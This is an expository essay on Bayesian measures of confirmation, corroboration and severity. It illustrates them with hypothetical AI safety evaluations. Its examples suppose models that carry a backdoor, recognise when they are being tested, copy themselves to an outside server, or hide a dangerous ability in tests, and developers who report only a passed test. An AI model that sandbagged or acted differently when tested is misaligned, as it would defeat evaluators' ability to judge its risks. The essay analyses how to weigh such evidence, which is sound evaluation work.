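
For evidence e and a hypothesis h, the best-known confirmation measures are:

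- Difference: p(h | e) − p(h)
- Ratio: p(h | e) / p(h)
- Likelihood ratio: p(e | h) / p(e | not h)
- Weight of evidence: the logarithm of the likelihood ratio
- Kemeny-Oppenheim: [p(e | h) − p(e | not h)] / [p(e | h) + p(e | not h)]

The difference measure is the amount of credence that the evidence adds to a claim. It matters for decisions because the expected harm from a danger is its probability times the harm it would cause. Evidence therefore raises the expected harm in proportion to the difference.

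The ratio, p(h | e) / p(h), is the factor by which the evidence multiplies the hypothesis's probability. By Bayes' theorem it equals p(e | h) / p(e), so it also compares how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true with how probable the assessor considered the evidence overall.

The likelihood ratio measures how well the evidence distinguishes h being true from h being false. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by this ratio. The odds that the model can recognise tests rose from 1:1 to 19:1, so the likelihood ratio is 19. People who start from different credences can agree on the ratio. The assessor and her colleague agreed on it for the sabotage test, even though the pass raised her credence by 0.13 and his by 0.16.

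*Measuring Confirmation* (Christensen 1999) reports that I. J. Good called the logarithm of this ratio the "weight of evidence". Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the weights of two findings add up if the findings are independent both when h is true and when h is false.

John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim's 1952 measure puts the likelihood ratio on a scale from −1 to 1. Evidence that proves the hypothesis gets 1, evidence that refutes it gets −1, and irrelevant evidence gets 0.

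| Finding | Credence before and after | Difference | Ratio | Likelihood ratio | Weight (base 10) | Kemeny-Oppenheim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | 0.001, 0.03 | 0.029 | 30 | 31 | 1.49 | 0.94 |
| Test recognition | 0.5, 0.95 | 0.45 | 1.9 | 19 | 1.28 | 0.90 |
| Theft | 0.01, 0.08 | 0.07 | 8 | 8.6 | 0.93 | 0.79 |

The evidence for test recognition is strongest by difference, followed by theft and then the backdoor. The ratio gives the reverse order. The likelihood ratio puts the backdoor first, then test recognition, then theft, and the last two columns must give the same order because they only rescale the likelihood ratio. The Kemeny-Oppenheim figures look like probabilities but aren't. The backdoor gets 0.94 although it is still only 3% probable.

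The measures disagree here because the three claims started from different credences. For a single claim with a fixed starting credence, all five measures rise with p(h | e), so an assessor can use any of them to judge which of two tests gave better evidence for that claim.

The ratio has another problem in risk reports, which often switch between evidence of danger and evidence against safety. Her credence that there is no backdoor falls from 0.999 to 0.97, a drop of about 3%. Her credence that the model can't recognise tests falls from 0.5 to 0.05, a drop of 90%. By the ratio measure, the finding about test recognition is the weakest of the three as evidence for a danger but the strongest as evidence against the corresponding safety claim. With the other measures, negating a claim reverses the direction of support but doesn't change the ranking.

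### Measure sensitivity

Philosophers often argue that one piece of evidence supports a hypothesis more than another does, without saying which measure of support they are using. In *The Plurality of Bayesian Measures of Confirmation and the Problem of Measure Sensitivity* (1999), Branden Fitelson showed that seven well-known arguments of this kind are valid only under some measures. He called this the problem of measure sensitivity.

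Evidence for a hypothesis usually also raises the probability of that hypothesis combined with something unrelated. Clark Glymour complained that a result in physics would then confirm the conjunction of quantum mechanics and the infallibility of the president of the Mormon Church. Bayesians usually reply that it does, but more weakly than it confirms quantum mechanics alone.

We can test the reply by combining "the model can recognise tests" with the unrelated claim that its developer will move offices this year, which has a probability of 0.2. The evidence raises the probability of the conjunction from 0.1 to 0.19.

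| Measure | Support for test recognition | Support for test recognition and an office move |
|---|---|---|
| Difference | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| Likelihood ratio | 19 | 2.1 |
| Ratio | 1.9 | 1.9 |

The reply works for the difference and the likelihood ratio but fails for the ratio. Hawthorne and Fitelson (2004) gave a version in which the addition need not be wholly unrelated, as long as it doesn't change how probable the evidence is given the hypothesis. Stories about AI catastrophe tend to be long conjunctions, so if an assessor uses the ratio, evidence for the opening step can support the whole story as strongly as it supports that step.

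In 1999 Fitelson thought the difference measure made all the arguments he had examined valid, but he had found no compelling reason to prefer it to the likelihood ratio. He and Hawthorne later reported strong grounds for preferring the likelihood ratio.

*The Problem of Measure Sensitivity Redux* (Brössel, 2013) shows that no single measure can make every important argument valid. It tests nine measures against requirements drawn from four arguments. None of the nine meets them all, and no other measure could, because two of the requirements contradict each other.

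Fitelson's requirement, which Brössel calls Logicality, is that evidence which proves a hypothesis should give it the maximum support. Continuity, which Brössel takes from Franz Huber, requires that if two hypotheses are about equally probable after the evidence, the more informative one should get more support. The two requirements conflict when you see a die land on six, which proves both "six" and "even". Logicality requires equal support for the two claims, but Continuity requires more for "six" because it rules out more possibilities. The difference measure satisfies Continuity here, giving "six" 5/6 and "even" 1/2, while the Kemeny-Oppenheim measure satisfies Logicality and gives both 1.

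Either answer about the dice seems intuitively defensible, and the right one for a report depends on its purpose. If logs prove that a model copied itself to an outside server, they also prove that it broke a rule. An investigator should treat the two claims as equally supported when asking whether either is still open to doubt, but not when asking what the logs revealed.

### Support as an extension of logic

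Crupi, Tentori and Gonzalez (2007), in *On Bayesian Measures of Evidential Support*, tried to narrow the choice of measures by treating support as an extension of deductive logic, in which evidence proves a claim, refutes it or does neither. They required that evidence which proves its claim always count as stronger than evidence which does not. The difference measure breaks this rule. Proving a claim that already had a credence of 0.9 adds only 0.1, while the assessor's finding added 0.45 to the credence in test recognition without proving it. Of the eight measures they listed, only Kemeny and Oppenheim's obeyed the rule.

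They then repaired the other seven. They divided each measure by the value it would have if the evidence proved the hypothesis, or, for unfavourable evidence, by the size of the value it would have if the evidence refuted it. All seven turned into the same new measure, which they called Z:

Z = [p(h | e) − p(h)] / [1 − p(h)] if the evidence favours h

Z = [p(h | e) − p(h)] / p(h) if it counts against h

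For favourable evidence, Z is the increase in the claim's probability divided by the largest increase possible. Z is 0.029 for the backdoor finding, 0.90 for test recognition and 0.071 for theft, which ranks them in the same order as the difference measure.

Kemeny and Oppenheim's measure also passes the first rule, so Crupi and colleagues needed a second to separate it from the measure that the seven formulas lead to. They required support to have the same symmetries as proof and refutation. For example, drawing a jack proves that the card is a face card, whereas drawing a face card only raises the probability of a jack from 1/13 to 1/3. A jack should therefore support "face card" more strongly than a face card supports "jack", but the ratio of the new probability to the old is 13/3 in both cases. Refutation is equally strong in both directions, since drawing an ace rules out a face card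 and vice versa. Crupi and colleagues want the same to hold for evidence that counts against a claim without refuting it.

Z meets this second rule, but none of the eight older measures does. The likelihood ratio fails it narrowly. In one example, two detectors are each 95% accurate, one for aces and the other for face cards. The likelihood ratio is 0.46 when the first detector's report of an ace is the evidence and the second's report of a face card is the hypothesis, and 0.50 when the two reports are swapped. This difference would trouble only someone who already thinks support should imitate deduction this closely.

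Crupi and colleagues also compared the measures with people's judgements, using data from an earlier experiment. An experimenter secretly picked one of two urns at random, one with 30 black balls and 10 white, the other with 15 black and 25 white. Each of 26 participants saw ten balls drawn from it without replacement and judged how strongly each draw affected the hypothesis that a particular urn had been picked.

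| Measure | Average correlation with judgements, mostly black urn | Mostly white urn |
|---|---|---|
| Z | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Kemeny-Oppenheim | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Difference | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| Updated probability of the urn | 0.49 | 0.51 |

The low figures in the bottom row suggest that people can distinguish how much a draw supports a hypothesis from how probable the hypothesis has become. The gap between Z and Kemeny-Oppenheim is small, and for the mostly black urn it was not statistically reliable. The experiment was also poorly suited to separating these two measures, because it began with each urn equally probable. When a claim starts at a probability of 0.5, the two measures always give the same number, as they do for test recognition (0.90). They differ most for improbable claims such as the backdoor, where Z gives 0.029 and Kemeny-Oppenheim gives 0.94. Even a clear result would have shown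 only how people use the idea of support, not how an assessor should use it.

### One true measure or several

Most Bayesians who write about confirmation have assumed that one measure is correct, a view Brössel calls monism. Monism is attractive to readers of a risk report because "strongly supports" would then mean the same thing throughout.

The likelihood ratio is probably the best candidate, because it agrees with intuition in cases where two simpler measures, the difference between the probabilities before and after the evidence and the ratio of those probabilities, disagree. In an example from George Schlesinger, inspectors find a flaw in a supposedly safe aircraft, which raises the probability of a crash on any flight from one in a billion to one in 100. In a second case, bad weather raises a soldier's risk of dying in a glider landing from 26% to 27%. The aircraft finding seems far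 stronger, but the difference makes the weather report very slightly stronger. Christensen gives a case where the ratio conflicts with intuition. Evidence that raises a hypothesis's probability from 0.0001 to 0.001 seems weaker than evidence that raises one from 0.1 to 0.9, but the ratios are 10 and 9. The likelihood ratio matches intuition in both examples, since it is about ten million for the aircraft and 1.05 for the gliders, and 10 and 81 for Christensen's two pieces of evidence.

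In *Confirmation, increase in probability, and the likelihood ratio measure*, Roche concludes that the likelihood ratio doesn't measure how much evidence increases a probability, on any of the four ways he considers of making that idea precise. He constructs one case where evidence raises a hypothesis's probability from about 0.0000004 to 0.01, and another where it raises the probability from 0.01 to 0.99. The likelihood ratio is more than 20,000 in the first case and about 9,800 in the second, although the first hypothesis is still almost certainly false and the second is now almost certainly true. Roche leaves open that the likelihood ratio measures something else well. A defender can accept his conclusion and reply that the ratio measures how well a finding separates true from false, which a finding can do very well while leaving an improbable claim improbable. But somebody who wants to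 know how far a credence moved would still need a different measure.

Christensen thinks the ordinary idea of support is indeterminate. He compares it to asking how much financial support a political candidate gets from an interest group. The answer could be the number of dollars, the group's share of the candidate's funds, or how badly the candidate would cope without the money. Nobody thinks that one of these is the true measure. James Joyce, who developed the accuracy argument for coherence, takes a similar view of two rival confirmation measures and writes that "there is no choice to be made here".

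Pluralism could easily become an excuse for using any formula. Brössel finds the view attractive but says its defenders must show that scientific reasoning needs more than one measure, and must give criteria for excluding useless ones. Joyce offers one constraint, which is that evidence must support h₁ more than h₂ if h₁ makes the evidence more probable than h₂ does and the falsity of h₁ makes it less probable than the falsity of h₂ does. All nine of Brössel's measures satisfy this constraint, so it excludes only very bad measures.

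In risk assessment, the first demand is easier to meet. A manager deciding whether to pay for a safeguard needs to know how much the evidence changed the probability of harm, which is the probability after the evidence minus the probability before it. A regulator who starts from a different probability can't use that difference, but she can multiply her own odds by the likelihood ratio if she accepts the assessor's likelihoods. The manager can't use the likelihood ratio in place of the difference. I see no comparable use for the ratio of the later probability to the earlier one in a report that already gives the other two measures.

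### Evidence that everyone already knows

All these measures have trouble with a fact that the assessor has already learned. Suppose the model passes the sabotage test, which raises her credence that it is safe from 0.8 to 0.93, and the next day she sits down to write her report. She is now certain of the pass, so p(pass) = 1 and

p(safe | pass) = p(safe and pass) / p(pass) = p(safe)

The difference is 0 and the ratio is 1. A pass now has probability 1 whether or not the model is safe, so the likelihood ratio is also 1. On her present credences, the test gives no support to a conclusion she holds largely because of the test. Glymour raised this problem of old evidence in 1980.

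Some Bayesians answer that nobody should be absolutely certain of an observation. Christensen shows that this hardly helps. Suppose the assessor allows a 1% chance that someone misreported the result.

| Measure | Before the test | Once she is 99% sure of a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Difference | 0.13 | 0.007 |
| Likelihood ratio | 3.2 | 1.1 |
| p(safe given a pass) − p(safe given a fail) | 0.70 | 0.70 |

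Christensen proposed the measure in the bottom row, which is the hypothesis's probability if the evidence is true minus its probability if the evidence is false. It equals the difference measure divided by p(not e). Dividing by p(not e) corrects for how little room she has left to become more confident in the evidence, so the result stays at 0.70 as long as she is not certain of it.

The correction fails when there are two pieces of evidence. Christensen imagines a man who gives a probability of 0.5 to the hypothesis that deer live in a wood. On the new measure, droppings at one spot and an antler at another would each support the hypothesis to a degree of about 0.5. He finds the droppings and becomes nearly certain that deer live there. The antler's support then falls almost to zero, because he would believe the hypothesis with or without it. When he finds the antler too, the support from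 the droppings falls for the same reason. Neither find then counts as significant evidence for the hypothesis, even though he believes it because of both.

He could instead measure how much each find raised his credence when he found it. But this makes the droppings strong evidence and the antler weak evidence merely because he found the droppings first. Or he could ask what his credence would have been if he had never learned of the antler. But it is often unclear what someone would have believed in that case, and he might have believed it for bad reasons.

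Christensen concludes that no formula based only on a person's present credences can match our judgements of support. When we call the antler good evidence of deer, we keep the man's general knowledge about deer and set aside the droppings. His credences don't show which beliefs are background and which are evidence, so the assessor has to decide in each case. That choice is another context-dependent parameter, and her report should state it. For example, the same test can raise the probability of safety from 0.8 to 0.93 when considered alone, yet add almost nothing to the earlier tests.

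For a planned test, she can write down her credences before running it and calculate the support from those. This isn't possible when the hypothesis comes after the evidence. Suppose evaluators have known for months that a model makes fewer mistakes when a prompt contains the word "evaluation", and a colleague then suggests that it recognises tests. The old fact seems to support his idea, but nobody had a credence in the idea when they learned the fact. Christensen treats this as a separate problem, which arises because people don't think of every hypothesis or see all its consequences in advance. One line of work treats the discovery that a hypothesis implies a known fact as new evidence. The evaluators can also estimate how probable the pattern would have been with and without test recognition, but they will already know that the pattern occurred.

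### Several measures, one set of credences

All these measures are calculated from the same coherent credences, so using several of them does not violate the probability axioms. The assessor can report a difference of 0.029 and a likelihood ratio of 31 for the same backdoor finding. She would be incoherent if she used a prior of 0.001 for one calculation and 0.01 for the other, and presented both as her credence at the same moment. She can also use Popper's formula for corroboration and the measures that some safety engineers use without becoming incoherent.

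Coherence also doesn't prevent her from choosing a measure because she likes the result. Suppose it is reasonable to call evidence strong if it adds at least 0.1 to a credence, and also reasonable to call it strong if its likelihood ratio is at least 10.

| Finding | By difference | By likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| The model passed the sabotage test, so it is safe | 0.13, strong | 3.2, weak |
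| Odd outputs, so there is a backdoor | 0.029, weak | 31, strong |

A developer who sees these results before choosing a measure can choose the difference and report strong evidence of safety and weak evidence of a backdoor, while a critic can choose the likelihood ratio and report the opposite. Both use one measure consistently, calculate correctly and break no axiom. But a reader who knows how they chose learns very little from the word "strong", because the developer would have looked for a way to report strong evidence of safety whatever the tests had shown.

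Naming the measure and the threshold before the test prevents this, although the measure may still not suit the reader's purpose. The assessor can also publish the credences before and after the evidence. "From 0.001 to 0.03" is about as short as "strong evidence", and a reader can calculate all five measures in the first table from those two numbers. Calculating Christensen's measure also requires p(e).

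## Judging a hypothesis that has survived tests

Many safety results report that something did not happen. A model fails to complete a dangerous task, or a team spends a month looking for a jailbreak and finds none. Standard statistics is little help in interpreting such results. In a significance test, a researcher states a precise null hypothesis, for example that an update has no effect on how often a model refuses, and rejects it if results at least as extreme as those observed would be very improbable if it were true. If the results are unremarkable, the standard textbook conclusion is only that the test failed to demonstrate an effect. Sprenger points out that this leaves open the scientist's main question, whether the result is a reason to accept the null hypothesis. Popper's theory of corroboration is an attempt to answer that question.

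### Popper's measure

Popper wanted corroboration to reward a hypothesis both for predicting the evidence well and for being bold. He equated a theory's content with its improbability, since a theory that rules out more is less likely to be true before anyone tests it. Write x for p(e | h), y for p(e) and z for the prior, p(h). His measure of how far evidence e corroborates hypothesis h is then:

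c(h, e) = (x − y) / (x + y − xz)

The result is positive if h makes the evidence more probable, 0 if h makes no difference, and −1 if the evidence refutes h. If the evidence proves h, the formula reduces to 1 − p(h), so a bolder hypothesis gets a higher value, just as the difference measure gave "six" more support than "even".

Tests rarely prove a hypothesis, though, and in other cases the formula works against Popper's aim. Suppose p(e) is 0.5 and two hypotheses each give the evidence a probability of 0.9.

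| Prior probability of the hypothesis | Calculation | Corroboration |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 / 0.95 | 0.42 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 / 1.31 | 0.31 |

The safer hypothesis gets the higher value. The prior appears only in the term subtracted in the denominator, so when evidence favours a hypothesis, raising its prior raises its corroboration.

Darrell Rowbottom (2013), in *Popper's measure of corroboration and P(h|b)*, objects that Popper could not consistently use the formula. Popper held that universal statements, such as laws of nature, have a logical probability of zero whatever the evidence. If he was right, the formula can't be applied to them, because p(e | h) is usually defined as p(e and h) divided by p(h), and p(h) would be zero. Testability has a similar problem. If it is 1 − p(h), every universal law scores 1, so the score can't be used to distinguish a bold law from a timid one.

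An assessor can avoid this by using her own credences, since nothing stops her from giving "this model never helps with a weapon" a probability above zero. But Popper wanted to avoid relying on personal credences. In *A Problem for Popper*, Rowbottom worries that if the probabilities are subjective, what counts as impressive evidence may become a matter of convention or whim. Rowbottom considers using probabilities shared by a community instead, which would at least stop each assessor from choosing her own.

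The formula also doesn't measure how likely a hypothesis is to pass its next test. The amateur philosopher Lee Kelly compares corroboration to a scorecard. Kelly argues in *On Corroboration* that past sunrises corroborate "the sun rises every morning" but not "the sun will rise tomorrow". The second claim follows logically from the first, as a reader objected, but a claim's corroboration need not extend to its consequences. Suppose an assessor thinks a model has an even chance of refusing on each of three days, independently of the other days, and then sees it refuse on the first two. By Popper's formula, "it refuses on all three days" gets 2/3 and "it refuses on the third day" gets 0. Her credence in the first claim has risen from 1/8 to 1/2, while her credence in the second is still 1/2.

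Most people would not treat the days as independent, so a run of refusals would make them more confident about the next one. That confidence comes from their credences about how the days are connected, and it would be a mistake to infer it from the corroboration of the universal claim.

### Sprenger's impossibility theorems

Popper's formula might simply be the wrong one. Sprenger shows that replacing it won't help, because no formula of this general kind can do what Popper wanted. He uses these conditions:

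- Formality: corroboration depends only on p(e | h), p(e) and p(h).
- Weak Law of Likelihood (a version of Joyce's constraint on support): of two mutually exclusive hypotheses, h₁ is better corroborated than h₂ if the evidence is at least as probable given h₁ as given h₂, and no more probable if h₁ is false than if h₂ is false. At least one of these comparisons must not be a tie.
- Screened-Off Evidence: adding completely irrelevant evidence makes no difference.
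- Irrelevant Conjunctions: if h guarantees the evidence, adding an unrelated and untested claim to h does not increase its corroboration.
- Weak Informativity: when two hypotheses predict the evidence equally well, the more probable one is not always better corroborated.
- Strong Informativity: when two hypotheses predict the evidence equally well, the less probable one is sometimes better corroborated.

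The Irrelevant Conjunctions condition addresses Glymour's complaint about tacking unrelated claims onto a theory. A result that corroborates the wave theory of light shouldn't corroborate "light is a wave and the chicken came before the egg" more strongly, because nobody tested the claim about the chicken. The Screened-Off Evidence condition is just as hard to reject. If a psychologist also records which days her laboratory is busy, the extra data shouldn't change how strongly her results corroborate her hypothesis about voice recognition.

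Sprenger derives both conditions from requirements that Popper himself laid down, and derives the Weak Law of Likelihood from them for hypotheses that start out equally probable. Popper therefore could not easily have objected that the conditions describe a different idea of corroboration from his own.

The first theorem is that no measure satisfies Formality, the Weak Law of Likelihood and either of the Informativity conditions together. To see why, suppose a measure gives a bold hypothesis at least as much corroboration as a safe one that predicts the evidence equally well. Let p(e) be 0.5, and let the priors be 0.4 for the safe hypothesis and 0.1 for the bold one. Formality means that the measure gives the same values to any pair of hypotheses with these probabilities, so we can pick a pair that exclude each other.

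| Hypothesis | Prior | Probability of the evidence if true | Probability of the evidence if false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.23 |
| Bold | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.46 |

The last column follows from the others. The safe hypothesis accounts for 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 of the evidence's total probability of 0.5. The remaining 0.14 is divided by the 0.6 probability that the safe hypothesis is false, so the evidence has a probability of about 0.23 if that hypothesis is false. The bold hypothesis accounts for only 0.09, so the evidence remains fairly probable if the bold hypothesis is false. Both hypotheses give the evidence the same probability if true, but the evidence is less probable if the safe one is false than if the bold one is. The Weak Law of Likelihood therefore requires the safe hypothesis to be better corroborated, which contradicts the supposition.

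Sprenger's 2015 proof has a small gap, because two mutually exclusive hypotheses with the required numbers don't always exist. If they had the priors of 0.5 and 0.1 used for Popper's formula, they would contribute 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 to the probability of the evidence, which is only 0.5. The evidence would then need a negative probability if both hypotheses were false. Someone could construct an artificial measure that rewards boldness only in cases like this and satisfies every condition. Extending the Weak Law of Likelihood to hypotheses that can both be true would close the gap, but Sprenger left those out because he thinks intuitions about them are less reliable.

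The second theorem, that no measure satisfies Formality, Screened-Off Evidence, Irrelevant Conjunctions and Strong Informativity together, doesn't have this problem. Adding the result of an unrelated coin toss to the evidence halves both p(e | h) and p(e), but Screened-Off Evidence requires corroboration to stay the same. For a given prior, corroboration can therefore depend only on the ratio of those two numbers. Values of 0.9 and 0.5, for example, must give the same result as 1 and about 0.56. When p(e | h) is 1, the hypothesis guarantees the evidence, and a less probable hypothesis with the same predictions could be the original one with an irrelevant claim added. By Irrelevant Conjunctions, that addition can't raise corroboration. By Formality, no other hypothesis with the same numbers can be better corroborated than the original either, which contradicts Strong Informativity.

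### How specific predictions earn support

Probability can reward boldness, because bold hypotheses often make the evidence more probable when they are right. The theorems don't rule this out, since they compare hypotheses that make the evidence equally probable. The psychologist Paul Meehl imagined two theories about next month's weather, one predicting three days of rain and the other predicting rain on the third, fourth and seventh days only. There are 4,060 ways to choose three days out of 30. If the vague theory makes them all equally probable and the specific prediction comes true, the likelihood ratio is 4,060 in favour of the specific theory.

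Van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers (2022), in *A Bayesian perspective on severity*, give a less extreme example, an imagined trial of two treatments for post-traumatic stress. Under a vague hypothesis, treatment A succeeds less than half the time and treatment B more than half. Under a specific one, A's success rate is between 20% and 30% and B's is between 70% and 80%. They compare each hypothesis with a general model in which every pair of success rates is equally plausible. In the imagined results, A helps a quarter of its patients and B helps three quarters.

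| Hypothesis | Likelihood ratio, 4 patients per treatment | Likelihood ratio, 20 patients per treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| Specific | 4.4 | 16.5 |

The specific hypothesis gets more support from eight patients than the vague one gets from 40. The vague hypothesis covers a quarter of the possible pairs of success rates, so its ratio cannot exceed 4. The specific one covers 1%, so its ratio could reach 100. It also loses support much faster if the results fall outside its range.

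This gives Popper much of what he wanted within the ordinary probability calculus. A hypothesis that makes a risky prediction and turns out right is better supported because of that prediction. It gets no extra support for being improbable, and it is not clear why it should. For example, "the model refuses every request and was trained on a Tuesday" is less probable than "the model refuses every request", but that is no reason to prefer it.

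### Severity

Popper also cared about how hard people had tried to refute a hypothesis. The philosopher Deborah Mayo has turned this idea into an approach to statistics. According to van Dongen and colleagues, she thinks data warrant a hypothesis only if the hypothesis fits them and probably would not have passed the test so well if it were false. Mayo (2018, *Rejection Fallacies*) calls results that don't meet this standard "bad evidence, no test".

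Suppose evaluators claim that fewer than 1% of a certain kind of attack succeed against a model. They try 100 such attacks and all of them fail. If the true success rate were 1%, at least one attack would have succeeded with probability 1 − 0.99^100, or 0.63, which is the severity with which the claim has passed. With 300 failed attacks, the severity would be 0.95. A higher true rate would make a success even more likely, so these figures are minimums if the claim is false. They hold only if the attacks represent those the model will face, so repeating one weak attack 300 times would not test the claim severely.

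In Mayo's example, a water plant has a faulty cooling system. The discharged water is normally about 150°F, and 153°F would be an emergency. A hundred measurements average 152°F, with a standard error of 1°F. If the true mean were 150°F, the average would have been lower than this about 98% of the time, so the claim that the mean is above 150°F passes a severe test. If the true mean were 153°F, an average of 152°F or less would occur only 16% of the time, so the claim that the mean is above 153°F has a severity of 0.16 and the data do not warrant it.

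Van Dongen and colleagues object that the figure of 0.16 would be the same if the normal temperature were 100°F, even though a reading of 152°F would then clearly call for action. They conclude that Mayo's measure ignores what is normal and how the competing hypotheses compare. This objection is weaker than they think, because a Bayesian who initially considered all temperatures equally plausible would also give "above 153°F" a probability of 0.16, whatever the normal temperature. The plant should act because a 16% chance of an emergency justifies it and because something has plainly gone wrong, but neither reason makes "above 153°F" better supported. They are right, however, that a test can be severe against one rival hypothesis and useless against another. In their example, a single white swan is enough to test "90% of swans are white" against "all swans are black", but testing it against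 "fewer than 80% are white" takes a large sample.

They also accept one of Mayo's complaints about Bayesian methods. Once the data are in, the likelihood ratio depends only on how probable those data were under each hypothesis, not on whether the experimenter would have kept collecting data if the results had looked different. Van Dongen and colleagues answer that severity is a property of the test's design. A Bayesian can calculate how often a test would mislead before running it. In one of their examples, a comparison of two groups of 36 people would produce misleading evidence for "no effect" 9.6% of the time when a moderate effect exists, and would be inconclusive 55% of the time. With 190 people in each group, those figures fall to 0.2% and 1%.

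Likelihoods can also account for some kinds of bad testing after the fact. In the sabotage test, safe models pass with probability 0.95 and unsafe ones with probability 0.30. An unsafe model would pass at least one of ten independent versions 97% of the time. If a developer runs all ten and reports only one that the model passed, the likelihood ratio for "the developer could report a pass" is therefore about 1.03, compared with 3.2 for a single planned test. A Bayesian who knows how the pass was selected will give it almost no weight. The assessor has to report that selection along with the result, because a reader who sees only the pass will be misled.

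### Comparing a hypothesis with its best rival

Sprenger considers several responses to his theorems. Dropping one of the substantive conditions seems arbitrary to him. Philosophers have split support into several concepts, but he sees no useful way to do the same with corroboration. Abandoning corroboration would leave scientists without an account of what a hypothesis gains by surviving a test. He therefore suggests dropping Formality and making corroboration relative to a partition.

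His reason is that measures of support usually compare a hypothesis with its negation, which lumps all the alternatives together. Suppose a model should recommend two suppliers equally often, and it recommends the first in 53 of 100 trials. The likelihood ratio for "the true rate is 50%" depends heavily on the alternative rate it is compared with.

| Alternative to a rate of 50% | Likelihood ratio for 50% |
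|---|---|
| Any rate from 0% to 100%, all equally plausible | 6.7 |
| Any rate from 40% to 60%, all equally plausible | 1.5 |
| Exactly 60% | 2.3 |
| Exactly 53% | 0.84 |

The first ratio is high mainly because the alternative includes rates such as 5% and 95%, which nobody would consider after seeing the data. Sprenger thinks such rates shouldn't affect how well the results corroborate 50%, and suggests comparing the hypothesis with its best-performing rival.

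As the last row shows, a hypothesis can be true and still fit the data worse than its best rival almost every time, because some nearby rate will fit better unless the data match the null hypothesis exactly. The rival hypothesis that all 100 recommendations had to come out exactly as they did even gives the data a probability of 1. An assessor who compares a hypothesis with its best rival therefore needs a reason to exclude such rivals. She could decide before the test that only a bias of ten percentage points or more would matter. The best rival is then a rate of 60%, and the ratio of 2.3 is modest evidence that the model has no bias large enough to matter.

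Sprenger notes that I. J. Good anticipated the idea in the 1960s, but with a list of numbers instead of one. Sprenger considers a list unhelpful in scientific practice. That may be true when a hypothesis has infinitely many rivals, but a risk report that distinguishes three or four possibilities can easily give a separate likelihood ratio for each.

Sprenger has also developed positive accounts of corroboration. *From Evidential Support to a Measure of Corroboration* (Sprenger 2014) derives two measures that he says don't commit their users to Bayesian or frequentist statistics (the tradition that judges methods by how often they go wrong). The chapter *Hypothesis Tests and Corroboration* repeats the two impossibility results and then characterises a more promising concept by axioms. *Degree of Corroboration* (Sprenger 2019) applies the idea to null hypotheses. He argues that neither confidence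 intervals nor Bayesian inference is a satisfactory way to evaluate hypothesis tests, and that degrees of corroboration would let scientists interpret non-significant results and reduce the bias against publishing them.

The practical aim is a good one for AI safety, where "we found no effect" is often the result that matters. But the later measures still require deciding which rival hypotheses to take seriously, and an example with only a few rivals shows how much depends on that decision.

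### A model that fails a dangerous task

Suppose evaluators ask a model to carry out a task that would be dangerous in the wrong hands, and it fails. They consider three explanations, with invented probabilities:

| Hypothesis | Probability of failing | Likelihood ratio for "lacks the ability" against this hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| It lacks the ability | 0.98 | |
| It has the ability and shows it | 0.10 | 9.8 |
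| It has the ability and does not show it in tests | 0.95 | 1.03 |

To compare "lacks the ability" with its negation, the assessor has to weight the two rivals. If she thinks an able model is nine times as likely to show its ability as not, an able model fails with probability 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.185. The likelihood ratio is then 0.98 / 0.185, or 5.3. A report could fairly call this moderate evidence that the model lacks the ability, although the ratio against the best rival alone is 1.03, which is almost no evidence.

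Mayo's notion of severity leads to the same conclusion. A model that has the ability and shows it would have succeeded with probability 0.90, so "lacks the ability" has passed a fairly severe test against that rival. A model that has the ability but doesn't show it would have succeeded with probability only 0.05. Mayo evaluates severity in the case where the hypothesis is false but hardest to tell apart from a true one, so applying her method here gives a severity of 0.05.

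Tokhadze (2022) thinks it is misleading at best to say that evidence supports a hypothesis if it raises the probability of the hypothesis but raises the probability of its alternatives just as much or more. In this example, the failure raises the probability that the AI system lacks the ability and also the probability that it has the ability and does not show it.

A Bayesian can reply that none of this requires a new measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the idea that evidence supports a hypothesis by undermining its competitors as central to Bayesian reasoning. An assessor who wants to know how the competitors are doing can look at her credences in all three hypotheses:

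| Hypothesis | Credence before | Credence after the failure |
|---|---|---|
| It lacks the ability | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| It has the ability and shows it | 0.45 | 0.08 |
| It has the ability and does not show it in tests | 0.05 | 0.08 |

The table shows that the third hypothesis gained. Her credence that the model has the ability fell from 0.50 to 0.16. But if the model does have it, the chance that it doesn't show the ability in tests rose from one in ten to slightly more than half. A report that gave only the 0.84 or only the ratio of 5.3 would leave this out, because both figures lump the two rivals together, which the probability axioms don't require.

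The three credences also help evaluators choose the next test. Repeating the same test would add little. If ten independent attempts all fail, the credence that the model has the ability and shows it becomes negligible, but the credence that it has the ability and doesn't show it is still about 0.07. The evaluators would do better to train the model on similar tasks first, which may bring out a hidden ability. Suppose that after this training, a model without the ability fails with probability 0.95, one that has it and was already showing it fails with probability 0.05, and one that has it but wasn't showing it fails with probability 0.30. A failure would then raise the credence that the model lacks the ability from 0.84 to 0.97 and lower the credence that it has a hidden ability to 0.03.

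Gardiner (2023) argues in *Corroboration* that corroboration, in the everyday sense of additional supporting evidence, rules out ways a claim could still be wrong as well as raising its probability. The training test is valuable for this reason, although in this case the gain can also be measured as a rise in probability.

### Unknown weights and missing rivals

The Bayesian reply assumes that the assessor can say how likely an able model is to hide its ability. This might be the thing she knows least about. Here is how the likelihood ratio for "lacks the ability" depends on it:

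| Probability that an able model does not show its ability | Likelihood ratio for "lacks the ability" |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9.8 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 1.03 |

The comparison with the best rival gives the lowest value in this table. It always does, because a weighted average of the rivals' likelihoods cannot exceed the highest of them. The assessor can therefore say that the likelihood ratio is at least 1.03 without choosing weights, and people who disagree about hidden abilities should all accept that figure if they accept the three failure probabilities.

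The partition-relative measure is most useful here, and it doesn't conflict with the probability axioms. Someone who uses a set of probabilities, one for each weighting she considers reasonable, will get the same lower bound. If she starts with a credence of 0.5 that the model lacks the ability and allows every weighting, her credence after the failure will range from 0.51 to 0.91. The best-rival ratio is a short way to tell readers that the low end of that range is barely above her starting credence.

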